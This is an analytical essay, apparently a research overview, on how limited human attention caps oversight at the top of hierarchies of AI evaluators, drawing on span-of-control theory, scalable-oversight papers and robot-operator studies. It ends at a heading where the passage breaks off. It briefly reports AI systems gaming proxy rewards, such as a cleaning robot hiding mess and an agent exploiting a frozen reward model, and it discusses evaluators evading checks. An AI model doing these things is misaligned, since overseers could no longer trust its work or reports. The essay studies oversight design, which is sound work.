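# Span of control and limited human attention at the top of AI evaluation hierarchies

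## What do managers' spans and AI evaluation hierarchies have in common?

In organization theory, span of control is the number of subordinates that one supervisor oversees directly. For a given workforce, narrower spans require more managers and more levels of management. Management writers have mostly attributed the limit on spans to managers' limited attention.

Developers of AI systems now face a version of the same problem. Their systems write more text and code than the developers can read, so they have other AI systems check the work, and sometimes have others check the checkers. A few people sit at the top and see a small part of what happens below them. This looks much like a firm with its managers, and people who design such arrangements often make the comparison. It fails in one respect, because a developer can cheaply copy AI evaluators at any level but cannot copy the people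 at the top.

### Two small hierarchies

An insurance office might have 125 clerks who settle claims, 25 supervisors who each oversee five clerks, five managers who each oversee five supervisors, and a director who oversees the managers. Every span of control in the office is then five. The director learns about the clerks' work mostly from reports, plus any files she pulls herself.

Suppose a company's chatbot answers 10,000 customer emails a day. Each answer is an output, a piece of work by an AI system that needs evaluating. An evaluator can be a person or an AI system, and each verdict it gives, on an output or on a lower-level evaluator's report, is a judgment. The company runs 100 copies of a language model as evaluators, and each copy grades 100 answers and writes a short report on them. Another AI evaluator reads the 100 reports, looks for copies that graded too leniently, and writes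 a single page. An employee reads that page in the morning and opens ten of the answers.

A layer is one level of evaluators between the work and the people at the top. Both examples have two layers, which are supervisors and managers in the office, and graders and the grader of graders at the company. Fan-out is the machine counterpart of span of control, meaning the number of items or agents that one evaluator handles. The fan-out at the company is 100, while the span in the office is five. The people at the top are the reviewers whose judgments nobody else in the hierarchy checks. At the company that is one employee, who has looked at ten answers and a page of text while the AI evaluators made 10,100 judgments.

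Researchers have built hierarchies of this sort. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes one for medical safety questions, with three tiers of AI reviewers that imitate a nurse, a physician and a specialist. Each reviewer gives a risk level, a confidence score and its reasons, and can flag the case for the tier above. The system brings in human clinicians for selected cases. Its upper tiers receive individual cases, whereas the second-layer evaluator in the email example receives a digest of everything. When the researchers removed tiers one at a time, safety suffered most from losing the lowest tier, which is the furthest from any person.

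OpenAI uses a simpler arrangement on its own code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues write that the volume of code from AI systems "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight", and propose automated review as one check on that code. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz describes an AI reviewer that runs on every internal pull request (a proposed change to the company's code).

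In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the concept of span of control from organization theory and ask how many AI agents one human expert can oversee before getting tired and making too many mistakes. They expect the answer to depend on the domain, how serious a mistake would be, and how capable the overseers and agents are.

### From an oversight budget to layers of evaluators

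Worry about too little human attention predates chatbots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including scalable oversight. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's designers want it to maximize something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has that much time for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that take less time to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that optimizes such a signal may learn to cover up the mess.

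Amodei and colleagues treated this as a question of how to use a "limited oversight budget", for instance by combining a few calls to a resource-intensive evaluation with many calls to an imperfect proxy. They formalized it as a variant of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward. In their variant, the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, though its performance in all of them counts. As a first experiment, they suggested showing the reward in a random 10 percent of episodes to see whether the agent still learns nearly as fast as when it sees every reward. They also sketched a hierarchy in which a top-level agent delegates to sub-agents, which delegate to sub-sub-agents, and each level rewards the one below. They note in a footnote that sub-agents might stray from the top-level agent's goals much as that agent might stray from humans' goals.

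A year later Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a learned proxy that worked on fairly complex tasks. They trained agents to play Atari games and to move simulated robots without giving the agents the score. Contractors instead watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip they preferred, which took three to five seconds on average. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each clip a total score r, and the modelled chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

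P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an option that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The reward model then scores the agent's behavior in place of those people. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the experiments with real human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. This is a hierarchy with one layer, in which people judge a sample and the reward model extrapolates from it to the rest.

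That only works if people can tell good work from bad. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modeling for cases where they can't, such as when the work is machine code or has effects that show up much later. People first train an agent, A₁, with a reward model on a task they can evaluate unaided. A₁ then helps them evaluate the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which helps them evaluate A₃, and so on.

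Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. To give it feedback unaided, the user would have to read every novel. With recursive reward modeling, a helper agent summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and traces how the characters develop, and the user judges the book with this help. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing a novel, and the user has already trained the helper on them with reward modeling. Leike and colleagues state that they assume evaluating a result is easier than producing it for many tasks. The list of helper jobs must also be complete, because the novel-writing agent can push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction.

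They compare the result to a company in which every manager, up to the chief executive, evaluates only their own reports. As the number of steps grows, the user does less of the evaluation and relies more on other agents, which may even be copies of one another. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes turn into larger ones at the next step. They also reproduce a discouraging result, from earlier work on Atari games, about evaluators that people stop correcting. The experimenters froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed.

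*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the comparison with a firm most explicitly, proposing AI systems built for "middle management". The model is a firm whose chief executive reads summaries from a few managers, asks for details when she wants them, and settles a limited number of questions herself. The appeal is that the amount of supervision grows exponentially with the depth of the hierarchy. *ARCHES* also distinguishes hierarchies with people only at the top from those with people at most or all levels. It finds the second design better for accountability, but warns that institutions may leave people out anyway to gain speed.

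Language models have since made evaluators much easier to set up, because a prompt with a list of criteria can replace a specially trained reward model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences about chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time, roughly as often as human experts agreed with one another, though this was an early result on fairly easy material. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the same line of work also found systematic biases in AI judges, and that human preferences remain an important reference for validating them. So even when no person looks at the outputs, someone has spent attention checking that the judge is good enough.

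Meanwhile, the meaning of "scalable oversight" changed. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. This is a different problem from the one in 2016. Reviewers who are better than the machine at everything still run out of time if there are too many outputs, while those who are worse will struggle to judge even one output a day. The two problems often occur together, but span of control mainly concerns reviewers' time.

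Researchers have studied the human hours less than one might expect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents the two definitions together, finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, and reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. The claim about production depends on what counts as a protocol, since Trębacz presents OpenAI's code review as scalable oversight in practice. The claim about the literature seems fair for AI output specifically, though researchers who study management, or operators who run several machines at once, have worked on closely related problems for decades.

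### Where the likeness ends

Attention is limited at every level of a firm. A supervisor of five clerks has no more hours in the day than the director, so to supervise the clerks more closely, the firm has to hire and train more supervisors, who in turn need managers.

The company with the chatbot can expand its hierarchy more easily. If 100 graders are too few, it runs 200. If the second layer misses things, it can have three evaluators read every report, or add a third layer. The extra computing power costs money, but the company doesn't have to recruit anyone. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* takes this idea to its extreme. A human chief executive of Google lacks the bandwidth to oversee 200,000 employees directly, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers, limited only by the supply of chips. Patel is 25 percent sure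 that this picture is roughly right, so it is speculative. He also cautions that shareholders outside such a firm would know as little as they do now, while the AI managers would know everything. The difficulty of getting a delegate to act in one's interest would shift to the relationship between people and machines.

The company could replace the employee at the top with an AI evaluator so that it could copy the top level too. But then either another person reads that evaluator's reports, which only adds a layer to the hierarchy, or no person does, and human oversight has ended. The company can also hire more employees for the top, but doubling their number only doubles the number of judgments they make.

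The volume of work may grow much faster than that. In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), computing power drives the cost of automating a task down exponentially, while slow feedback and scarce expertise push the cost of human verification up. The model predicts that firms will deploy unverified work rather than slow down. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, and then has to decide which ones deserve scrutiny.

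### A million outputs a day

Suppose that an AI developer's systems produce 1,000,000 outputs a day and that a bottom layer of AI evaluators judges each output once. Ten people sit at the top. Each of them can make 50 careful judgments a day, which allows a little under ten minutes per judgment in an eight-hour day without breaks. Their review capacity, H, is

H = 10 × 50 = 500 judgments a day.

Coverage is the share of bottom-layer judgments that a person checks directly rather than sees only in a summary. Here it is at most 500 of 1,000,000, or 0.05 percent. It is lower if the ten people also read reports from higher layers, because that leaves them less time to check judgments. Adding any number of AI evaluators at any layer does not raise coverage.

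These figures are invented, and 50 a day per person may seem too few. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues took about four seconds a judgment. At that pace, the same ten people would make 72,000 judgments in eight hours, still leaving about 93 percent of the total unchecked. Four seconds may be enough to judge a clip of a simulated robot, but it is hardly enough to judge a change to a program. Checking all million carefully would take 20,000 people, who would themselves need managers.

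## Why can a human manager supervise only so many people?

Armies kept spans of control narrow long before anyone had a theory to explain why. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that the average brain can effectively handle three to six others. He thought that two subordinates would give a man too little to do and that six would give most bosses a ten-hour day. He described a politician who took charge of munitions, let seventeen subordinates come to him directly, and nearly died of overwork. Around the same time, the president of General Electric said at a dinner that eight or nine people reported to him. He thought this was too many and was reorganizing to reduce the number to four or five.

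Graicunas, a Lithuanian-American management consultant, quoted both remarks in *Relationship in Organization* (1937), a paper he had first published in 1933. He thought that bosses would keep taking on subordinates until someone proved the principle, because everyone involved had a motive. Subordinates want access to the highest possible superior, while bosses gain prestige from each department they add and take any attempt to relieve them as an attack on their competence.

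### Counting relationships

Graicunas began with the span of attention. Most people can repeat back no more than six digits, and he assumed that other mental work has a similar limit. He then argued that supervisors underestimate their burden because they count only the people who report to them.

Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He has a direct relationship with each, which makes two. He can also speak to them as a pair, which Graicunas counts as two more relationships because each behaves differently when the other is there. If Dick and Harry are to work together in Tom's absence, Tom also has to bear in mind what each thinks of the other, which brings the total to six.

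With n subordinates there are n direct relationships and n(n − 1) cross relationships between one subordinate and another. For the group relationships, Graicunas lists every possible group of two or more subordinates and counts it once for each member, which gives n(2^(n−1) − 1). The total is

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

For four subordinates this is 4 × (8 + 3) = 44, for five it is 5 × (16 + 4) = 100, and for eight it is 8 × (128 + 7) = 1,080. He also gave a lower count, in which each pair and each group counts only once.

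| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total | Modest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 41 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 | 283 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 5,110 | 5,210 | 1,068 |

The groups account for most of the growth, because each new subordinate roughly doubles the number of possible groups. Graicunas pointed out that a fifth subordinate raises the total by 127 percent while adding 20 percent to working capacity. The 20 percent figure is right only if the supervisor counts as a worker too. He concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates and most probably four.

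Graicunas counted the relationships correctly, but his conclusion doesn't follow from the count. Nothing in the paper shows that supervisors keep track of every possible group, or that a group of three who never meet takes any attention at all. The paper also says that the count for a group of twelve "explains many notorious military disasters", but gives no examples. Graicunas admitted that he could not weigh the different kinds of relationship against each other, and he used the largest count because it seemed safest. He then assumed that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates. His limit is therefore an assumption, and assuming that supervisors can watch 1,016 group relationships would give a span of eight by the same reasoning.

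Graicunas's exception for routine work is more useful. If the difficulty comes from relationships among subordinates, it mostly disappears when their work is unconnected. He mentioned workers at the bottom of an organization who each have their own task, and head offices with branches far apart. He also cited a British infantry general in the First World War who had six direct subordinates, three of whom commanded brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

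Lyndall Urwick, the British management writer who co-edited the volume with the 1937 reprint, drew from this the rule that a superior can directly supervise five, or at most six, subordinates whose work interlocks. People tend to remember the number and forget the condition about interlocking work, which matters a great deal for AI evaluators. The 100 graders at the chatbot company judge separate emails and never deal with one another, so Graicunas's argument gives no reason to limit their number. It would apply, if at all, to evaluators that argue with each other or divide up a single piece of work.

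### Simon's objection

Herbert Simon, then a political scientist at the Illinois Institute of Technology, thought the rule had bigger problems than the number. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) compared the accepted principles of management to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. One principle is to keep spans narrow and another, just as plausible, is to keep the number of layers low, but managers can't do both with a workforce of a given size.

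He illustrated this with two reports on the same small health department that recommend opposite changes, though each is convincing when read alone. In one, eleven employees all report to the health officer, who is overwhelmed by detail. The remedy is to put a medical officer in charge of the clinics and appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the other, the department already has these supervisors, and the problem is red tape. The four best-trained of its twelve employees spend their time on administration, and matters wait for one review after another. The remedy is to abolish the posts of chief inspector and head nurse, so that nine people report to the health officer.

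Narrow spans cause red tape because when two employees need a decision, their question has to go up the hierarchy until it reaches a superior they share, and the answer then has to come back down. In the insurance office with 125 clerks and spans of five, two clerks in different parts of the office may share no superior below the director, so their question passes through a supervisor and a manager first. That office has 31 people in supervisory posts, including the director. If each supervisor took 25 clerks instead, the office would need only five supervisors and the director, with one fewer layer, but the supervisors would know much less about each clerk.

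Since both widening and narrowing the span have disadvantages, Simon asked where the optimum lies. He complained that proponents of narrow spans had suggested three, five and even eleven without explaining how they arrived at the number. The complaint is fair in substance, because Graicunas had assumed the decisive limit, but it is a little hard on him, since his paper was in the same 1937 volume that Simon cited for other purposes. Simon did not supply an optimum either. His argument shows that finding one requires knowing the disadvantages on both sides, which will differ between organizations.

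### Time as something to buy

Economists later tried to calculate the best span. In their models, a manager's time is scarce, but the firm can buy more of it by hiring more managers, so the best span depends on what that time costs and what it achieves. The models generally don't assume a fixed number of people that a brain can handle.

Geanakoplos and Milgrom (1988), in *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention*, assume that everyone in the firm wants the same thing. Nobody is lazy and nobody lies. The managers' only problem is that they don't know enough, so they have to choose what to learn as well as what to do. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, describe the model in a simplified form. A firm has to divide resources among many units in a way that keeps total costs low, but nobody knows in advance how costly each unit will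 be. A manager finds out by studying a unit, and what she observes is

true cost + error / (ability × time spent)

A manager with eight hours can spend four hours on each of two units. With eight units, she has one hour for each, and her error about each unit is four times as large. She tells each subordinate only how much they have been allotted, and the subordinates then study their own parts of the firm and divide their allotments further. Additional managers help because they give the firm more hours of study on which to base its decisions.

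In this model, the firm hires fewer managers when their wages rise and more when information becomes more valuable. It hires the most managers when their ability is intermediate. If managers are bad at learning about units, they aren't worth their wages and the firm hires few. If they are very good, a few of them achieve all the available savings. For a given number of units, fewer managers means wider average spans, so a firm may have wide spans either because its managers are very good or because they are bad at learning about units.

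In this model, each added subordinate makes the manager's picture of every other unit somewhat worse, with no sudden breakdown at the seventh. The firm stops adding subordinates when that loss exceeds the saving in wages. I think this is the more believable account of attention, though it assumes that everyone shares a common goal, so subordinates never hide high costs and the manager never has to wonder whether a report is true.

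Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, look at how long decisions take and leave out what managers learn. For a hierarchy overseeing a given number of productive units, they look for the spans that minimize the sum of wages and the costs of delay. They find that spans should widen further down the hierarchy. The less wages matter compared with time, the less spans should differ between levels, and if wages don't matter at all, spans should be equal throughout.

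A toy example with invented numbers shows why. A head office oversees 64 workshops through one layer of managers, and every decision waits at each level for a time proportional to the span there. With eight managers who each oversee eight workshops, a decision waits 8 + 8 = 16 units of time. With four managers who each oversee 16 workshops, it waits 20 units, but the firm saves four salaries. With 16 managers who each oversee four workshops, it also waits 20 units, and the firm pays eight more salaries than it would with eight managers. A firm that cares only about speed will therefore choose equal spans, while one that also cares about wages may accept some delay to have wider spans at the bottom, where most of the managers are. Neither has a reason to make the span wider at the top, because that adds both delay and salaries.

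Keren and Levhari point to evidence that spans widen down the hierarchy in businesses and are more uniform in armies, where cost is secondary. This fits their model, but the pattern in businesses would also fit Graicunas's account, because he expected wider spans at the bottom, where the work interlocks less. We therefore can't determine from that pattern whether salaries or interlocking work produce it.

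### Announced and unannounced checks

Much of a supervisor's job is checking whether people are working. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) asked whether such checking limits how large a firm can grow. Oliver Williamson had earlier assumed that a firm loses some control at every layer, and Calvo and Wellisz wanted to derive that loss from people's incentives.

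Mookherjee (2009) describes their model in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. Workers and supervisors are identical, and they like money and dislike effort. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates. The more time a subordinate gets, the more likely the firm is to learn what fraction of the week that person worked. If the firm learns that someone worked 60 percent of the week, it pays 60 percent of the wage, but it pays the full wage if it learns nothing. Supervisors report their findings honestly.

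An owner who supervises everyone herself soon reaches a limit. Each additional worker lowers the chance that she checks any particular one, so all of them work less, and eventually the firm loses money. She can hire supervisors, but they dislike effort as much as the workers do, so she has to check them too. One might expect slacking to increase a little at every layer, until the workers at the bottom of a large firm hardly work at all.

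In the model, the owner can offer supervisors the same wage and the same chance of being checked that workers had in the small firm. The supervisors then face the same choice as those workers and put in the same effort, which is enough to give the people below them the same chance of being checked. The same holds at each layer below, and the owner checks only the people directly under her. If running the small firm earned her more than doing all the work herself, her profit grows without limit as she adds layers.

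The result depends on employees not knowing when they will be watched. Suppose they do know, and work only then. To get 40 people to work half the week, the firm needs 20 full weeks of supervision every week. The supervisors also work only while someone watches them, so the layer above must supply another 20 weeks, and so must every layer up to the owner, who has only one week of her own time. However many supervisors she hires, she can keep only two people working half the time. If supervisors can make some unannounced checks, each can keep several people working, and the limit disappears.

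This is perhaps the most encouraging result in the classical literature for AI evaluation, since it describes a fixed amount of attention at the top sustaining a hierarchy of any depth. It carries over only if AI evaluators respond to the chance of a check as employees respond to the chance of losing pay, and only if they cannot tell checked cases from the rest. Even then, the checks would only deter slacking. They would not improve the accuracy of an evaluator that already tries hard and is still wrong.

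The assumption of honest reports also matters. Mookherjee describes a model by Jean Tirole in which a supervisor can sometimes prove that a worker had an easy job. The proof would save the owner a bonus, so the worker has a reason to bribe the supervisor to suppress it. The owner can make a bribe less attractive by rewarding the supervisor for disclosing the proof or by shrinking the bonus, but she generally ends up with lower profits or less effort from the worker. Later economists tried to use such collusion to explain why firms don't grow forever. One sketched an example in which collusion limits firm size, while another found no limit when supervisors with overlapping areas check each other's reports. Mookherjee concludes that economists still lack a workable model of firm size based on supervision and collusion. The theory is therefore much weaker at explaining where the limit lies than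 why attention is scarce.

### Spans in large companies

Evidence from large American companies suggests that five or six is not a real limit. Rajan and Wulf studied over 300 of these companies in *The Flattening Firm* and found that the number of positions reporting directly to the chief executive had risen significantly, while the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads had fallen. The average number of managers between the two fell from 1.58 in 1986 to 1.15 in 1999, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Move from Tall to Flat*. The average number of division heads reporting directly to the chief executive tripled, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Flattening Corporation*.

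The trend continued into the 2000s. A chart in Harvard Business Review's *How Many Direct Reports*, which draws on two studies of large companies, puts the average number of positions reporting to the chief executive at 4.7 in 1986–1990, 6.5 in 1996–1999 and 9.8 in 2004–2008. By Graicunas's formula, going from five subordinates to ten multiplies the number of relationships by 52. Chief executives probably didn't increase their attention 52-fold, or have that much to spare before.

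Graicunas's exception for separate work does not apply here, because most of the additional positions went to functional specialists, such as heads of finance or personnel, whose work affects everyone else's. He had predicted that this kind of specialization would make narrow spans more important.

But the role of a direct report may also have changed at these companies. Rajan and Wulf found that more division heads became officers of the firm, and that those who moved closer to the chief executive in the hierarchy received higher pay and stronger long-term incentives. They interpreted this as delegation of authority. A chief executive who lets ten people run their own divisions may give each of them less attention than one who directs the work of five. An organization chart doesn't show how closely managers supervise the people who report to them.

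The trend may also have reversed at the very top. The Official Board, which sells data on company hierarchies, reports in *Why top companies are slimming their C-suites* that the average number of executives directly under the chief executive in the Fortune Global 500 fell from 12.0 in 2022 to 10.9 in 2025. The decline was concentrated in some regions, and the average rose slightly in Asia-Pacific and Latin America. The 2025 average was still about twice what Urwick allowed.

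### What chief executives do with more subordinates

Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2012), in *Span of control and span of activity*, studied attention more directly by combining the organization charts of 65 companies with detailed records of how their chief executives spent their working time. Chief executives with more direct reports spent more time with subordinates and in large meetings, and less on unplanned activities. Those with a chief operating officer, a deputy who runs the company's daily business, spent less time with people inside the company and more on unplanned and one-to-one activities.

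This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which a supervisor divides a fixed amount of attention among subordinates. The chief executives with wide spans gave their subordinates more time in total, which they must have taken from something else. They also relied on meetings with many participants, where one hour can reach ten people. Graicunas treated groups as an extra burden on the supervisor, but these executives seem to have used them to save time. Time records can't show whether a subordinate gets as much from a shared meeting as from a private conversation.

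In *Span of Control and Span of Attention*, a summary of their research, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues describe their findings as correlations, which don't show that wide spans caused the meetings. They note that executives say they widen their spans to get more involved in internal operations. If so, that wish would explain both the number of subordinates and the hours spent with them. A large or complicated company might also need both a wide span and many meetings. The researchers left the link between spans and company performance to later work, so this combination might be a good arrangement or a time-consuming way of coping with a bad one.

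Executives' own estimates of how they spent their time differed considerably from the records, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask managers whether they can cope.

### Flatter firms and AI

Spans have also grown recently for ordinary managers. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the average American manager now has 12 direct reports, nearly double the figure in 2013, when the polling company Gallup began tracking it. The article credits the number to both Gallup and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so its origin is unclear. A few very large teams can also raise the average considerably without any change for most people. Lichtenberg mentions a new AI engineering division at Meta with 50 employees per manager.

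Lichtenberg calls AI both the cause of wider spans of control and the justification for them, but the article has better evidence for the justification. Companies have been cutting middle managers to save money, and software that writes summaries and schedules meetings makes the cuts easier to defend. Companies might have made many of the same cuts without it. In a survey Lichtenberg cites, 75 percent of HR executives believed that managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities, which suggests that some firms widened spans before managers had the capacity to supervise more people.

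*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) describes a larger study by Michael Ewens and Xavier Giroud, who followed more than 3,100 US public firms over time and found that the firms reduced their management layers after adopting AI. The order of events makes it less likely that flattening led firms to adopt AI, but something else could have led to both, such as a new chief executive or pressure to cut costs. An outsider who counts layers also can't tell whether AI took over some of the managers' work or the firm simply stopped doing that work.

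Farach cites a 2014 study in which information technology moved decisions down the hierarchy and communication technology moved them up. AI systems both inform people and carry messages between them, so "AI adoption" may combine effects that partly cancel out.

Farach, who works at Microsoft, offers a model of how far spans could widen. Each subordinate takes up a share c of the manager's time, so the largest possible span is 1/c. AI reduces the routine part of this share, but a floor f remains for consequential decisions that the manager can't cheaply try out beforehand. Farach's example is a newsroom in which AI writes the short routine items, while the choice to publish a disputed story stays with an editor. The share is

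c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

where c₀ is the share before AI, K is the amount of AI the firm uses and γ is how effectively it removes routine work.

Suppose each subordinate takes a fifth of a manager's time, which allows a span of five, and a quarter of that time goes to decisions that AI can't take over. Each subordinate then needs at least 5 percent of the manager's time, and this floor limits the span to 20 however good the AI becomes. If AI removes half of the remaining, routine work, the span rises to eight. If it removes 90 percent, the span rises to about 15. With a floor of zero, the same improvements would allow spans of 10 and 50, with no upper limit.

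This improves the old question about spans by asking how much attention each subordinate needs after everything else has been automated. It doesn't answer the question, because Farach assumed the floors rather than measuring them, and calls the numerical results illustrations, not estimates. The model is also about managers of people. Supervising AI agents may also take some time per agent, but Farach cautions that treating the two kinds of time as the same would need a separate test.

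## How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have been estimating since the early 2000s how much of a person's time each machine takes. From this they calculate a limit on an operator's fan-out. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the formula, which goes back to a proposal by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

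Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to deal with the robot each time it needs attention.

Suppose a robot can run for four minutes on its own and then needs one minute of instructions. While it runs, the operator has time to instruct four other robots, so the fan-out is (4 + 1) / 1 = 5. The fan-out would be nine if either the robot could run for eight minutes or the operator could give the instructions in 30 seconds.

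This calculation assumes that the robots need attention one after another, so the operator is always busy and no robot ever waits. If instead each robot's running time and the time the operator takes to restart it vary randomly around the same averages (exponentially, in the usual textbook model), some robots will stop while the operator is busy with another. On average, one of the five robots is then waiting at any moment, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. About 3.2 robots are working, compared with four if they took turns. Adding three robots raises this to 3.9, but adding more cannot raise it above four, because the operator restarts at most one robot a minute on average and each then runs for an average of four minutes.

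So we should expect the benefit of extra robots to level off gradually, and this may happen with fewer or more robots than the formula gives.

### Simulated robots and drones

Olsen and Wood looked for this leveling off in experiments with simulated robots at three levels of autonomy. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014), the participants directed a search by assigning goals to the robots, and returns diminished after about eight robots. Olsen and Wood expected the plateau to depend heavily on the task, so eight, like Urwick's five or six, is not a general limit.

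Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, calculated a limit first and then tested people on both sides of it. Their operators wear a headset that shows a miniature city in three dimensions, where simulated drones inspect the outside of buildings. The drones fly by themselves most of the time, and the operator has three kinds of work to do. The researchers took the durations from three pilot studies and the frequencies from the design of their simulation:

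| Work | Time it takes | How often each drone needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a drone after charging | 5 seconds | every 526 seconds |
| Planning a new route | 51 seconds | 0.4 times in seven minutes |
| Flying by hand after a loss of GPS | 38 seconds | 0.4 times in seven minutes |

Together, these mean that the operator interacts with each drone once every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds on average. Each drone therefore takes up about 9.4 percent of the operator's time, and 263 / 24.8 gives a fan-out of 10.6. The 263 seconds include both neglect time and interaction time, so this is the same formula. The result depends on how often the researchers made the GPS fail. If it failed twice as often, the same calculation would give 7.7.

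The researchers chose fleets of five, 10 and 15 drones to test sizes below and above the estimate. Six experienced drone pilots each flew all three fleet sizes, in varying order, in seven-minute sessions. Three times per session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many more would probably stop within a minute. A score of 1 means every answer was right.

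| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Workload, on a 10-point scale | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The pilots had already lost much of their knowledge of the individual drones by the time they had ten, which is slightly below the calculated limit. Judging them by output would miss this, because the total score (points per drone multiplied by the number of drones) kept rising, from 198 with five drones to 382 with ten and about 480 with 15. The pilots also worked differently with large fleets. One pilot changed routes to finish small buildings first when he had five drones, but only tried to keep the drones safe when he had too many to do this.

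Progress per drone may have been slower with 15 drones simply because the fleet was running out of points to inspect, having covered 480 of the buildings' 532. The study also had only six pilots, and their scores with 15 drones varied widely. The drop in awareness between five and ten drones is the most convincing result because it is large compared with the differences between pilots.

Xu, Garcia and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound because real drones would have delays and worse video, and they consider five to ten the practical range. Most of the professional pilots thought five was realistic for real flights. One said he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

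People are at the top of an evaluation hierarchy because somebody should know whether the work below is any good, so their awareness matters more than the number of inspection points. The number of machines per person that maximizes output can be too many for that person to stay aware of the work's quality, and nobody would notice this from the output alone.

### One command for many machines

Other operators have controlled far more machines. In a field experiment in November 2021, Taranta and colleagues at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman had one person control 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles. The operator gave high-level commands to the swarm, and software turned these into movements for each vehicle. This is consistent with the formula, because a command that reaches thirty vehicles is one interaction with a group instead of thirty with its members. The experiment shows that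 one person can direct 174 vehicles this way, but it doesn't show how many a person can watch.

Taranta and colleagues also explain when the total effort grows faster than the number of machines. Twice as many robots need twice as many commands if they work independently. But when two robots push a box together, each at one corner, the operator has to keep switching between them to keep it straight, so each robot makes the other harder to control. Graicunas made the same exception for subordinates whose work doesn't interlock.

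An extreme case is a swarm in which every robot receives the same signal. Becker and colleagues put such swarms into an online game, which people played more than 11,000 times. In one task, players pushed a large block through a maze with one to 500 robots, while the total force stayed the same. They were fastest with around 130. In another task, players who saw only the swarm's average position and spread beat those who saw every robot.

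So a summary can be better than full information if the operator only has to steer the group as a whole. It doesn't help find one robot that has gone wrong, which an evaluator at the top often wants to do. The display that showed the swarm's outline, which a single straggler could stretch, gave the worst results.

### Management by exception

Supervisors of people who mostly manage by themselves face similar arithmetic. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model in which workers solve the easy problems and take the hard ones to an expert. A firm arranged this way saves on knowledge, because only the few experts have to learn the hard cases. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, set out a simple version in which the number of workers per expert is

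span = 1 / (time per question × share of problems workers cannot solve)

with time measured in units of what a worker needs for one problem.

Suppose a clerk at the insurance office settles one claim an hour and can handle 80 percent of claims alone. Each of the others takes half an hour of the supervisor's time, so the span is 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10. Equivalently, each clerk needs half an hour of help every five hours, and 5 / 0.5 = 10. Clerks who know more need their supervisor less often, just as robots with more autonomy need their operator less often. Clerks who could handle 90 percent of claims alone would double the span to 20, but the firm would have to pay each of them for the extra knowledge.

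The model assumes that workers recognize the problems they can't solve. A clerk who wrongly settles a difficult claim without asking takes none of the supervisor's time, so overconfident clerks would make the span look wider. The same goes for AI evaluators, and whether they can escalate the right cases is a separate question.

### Does better AI keep raising the limit?

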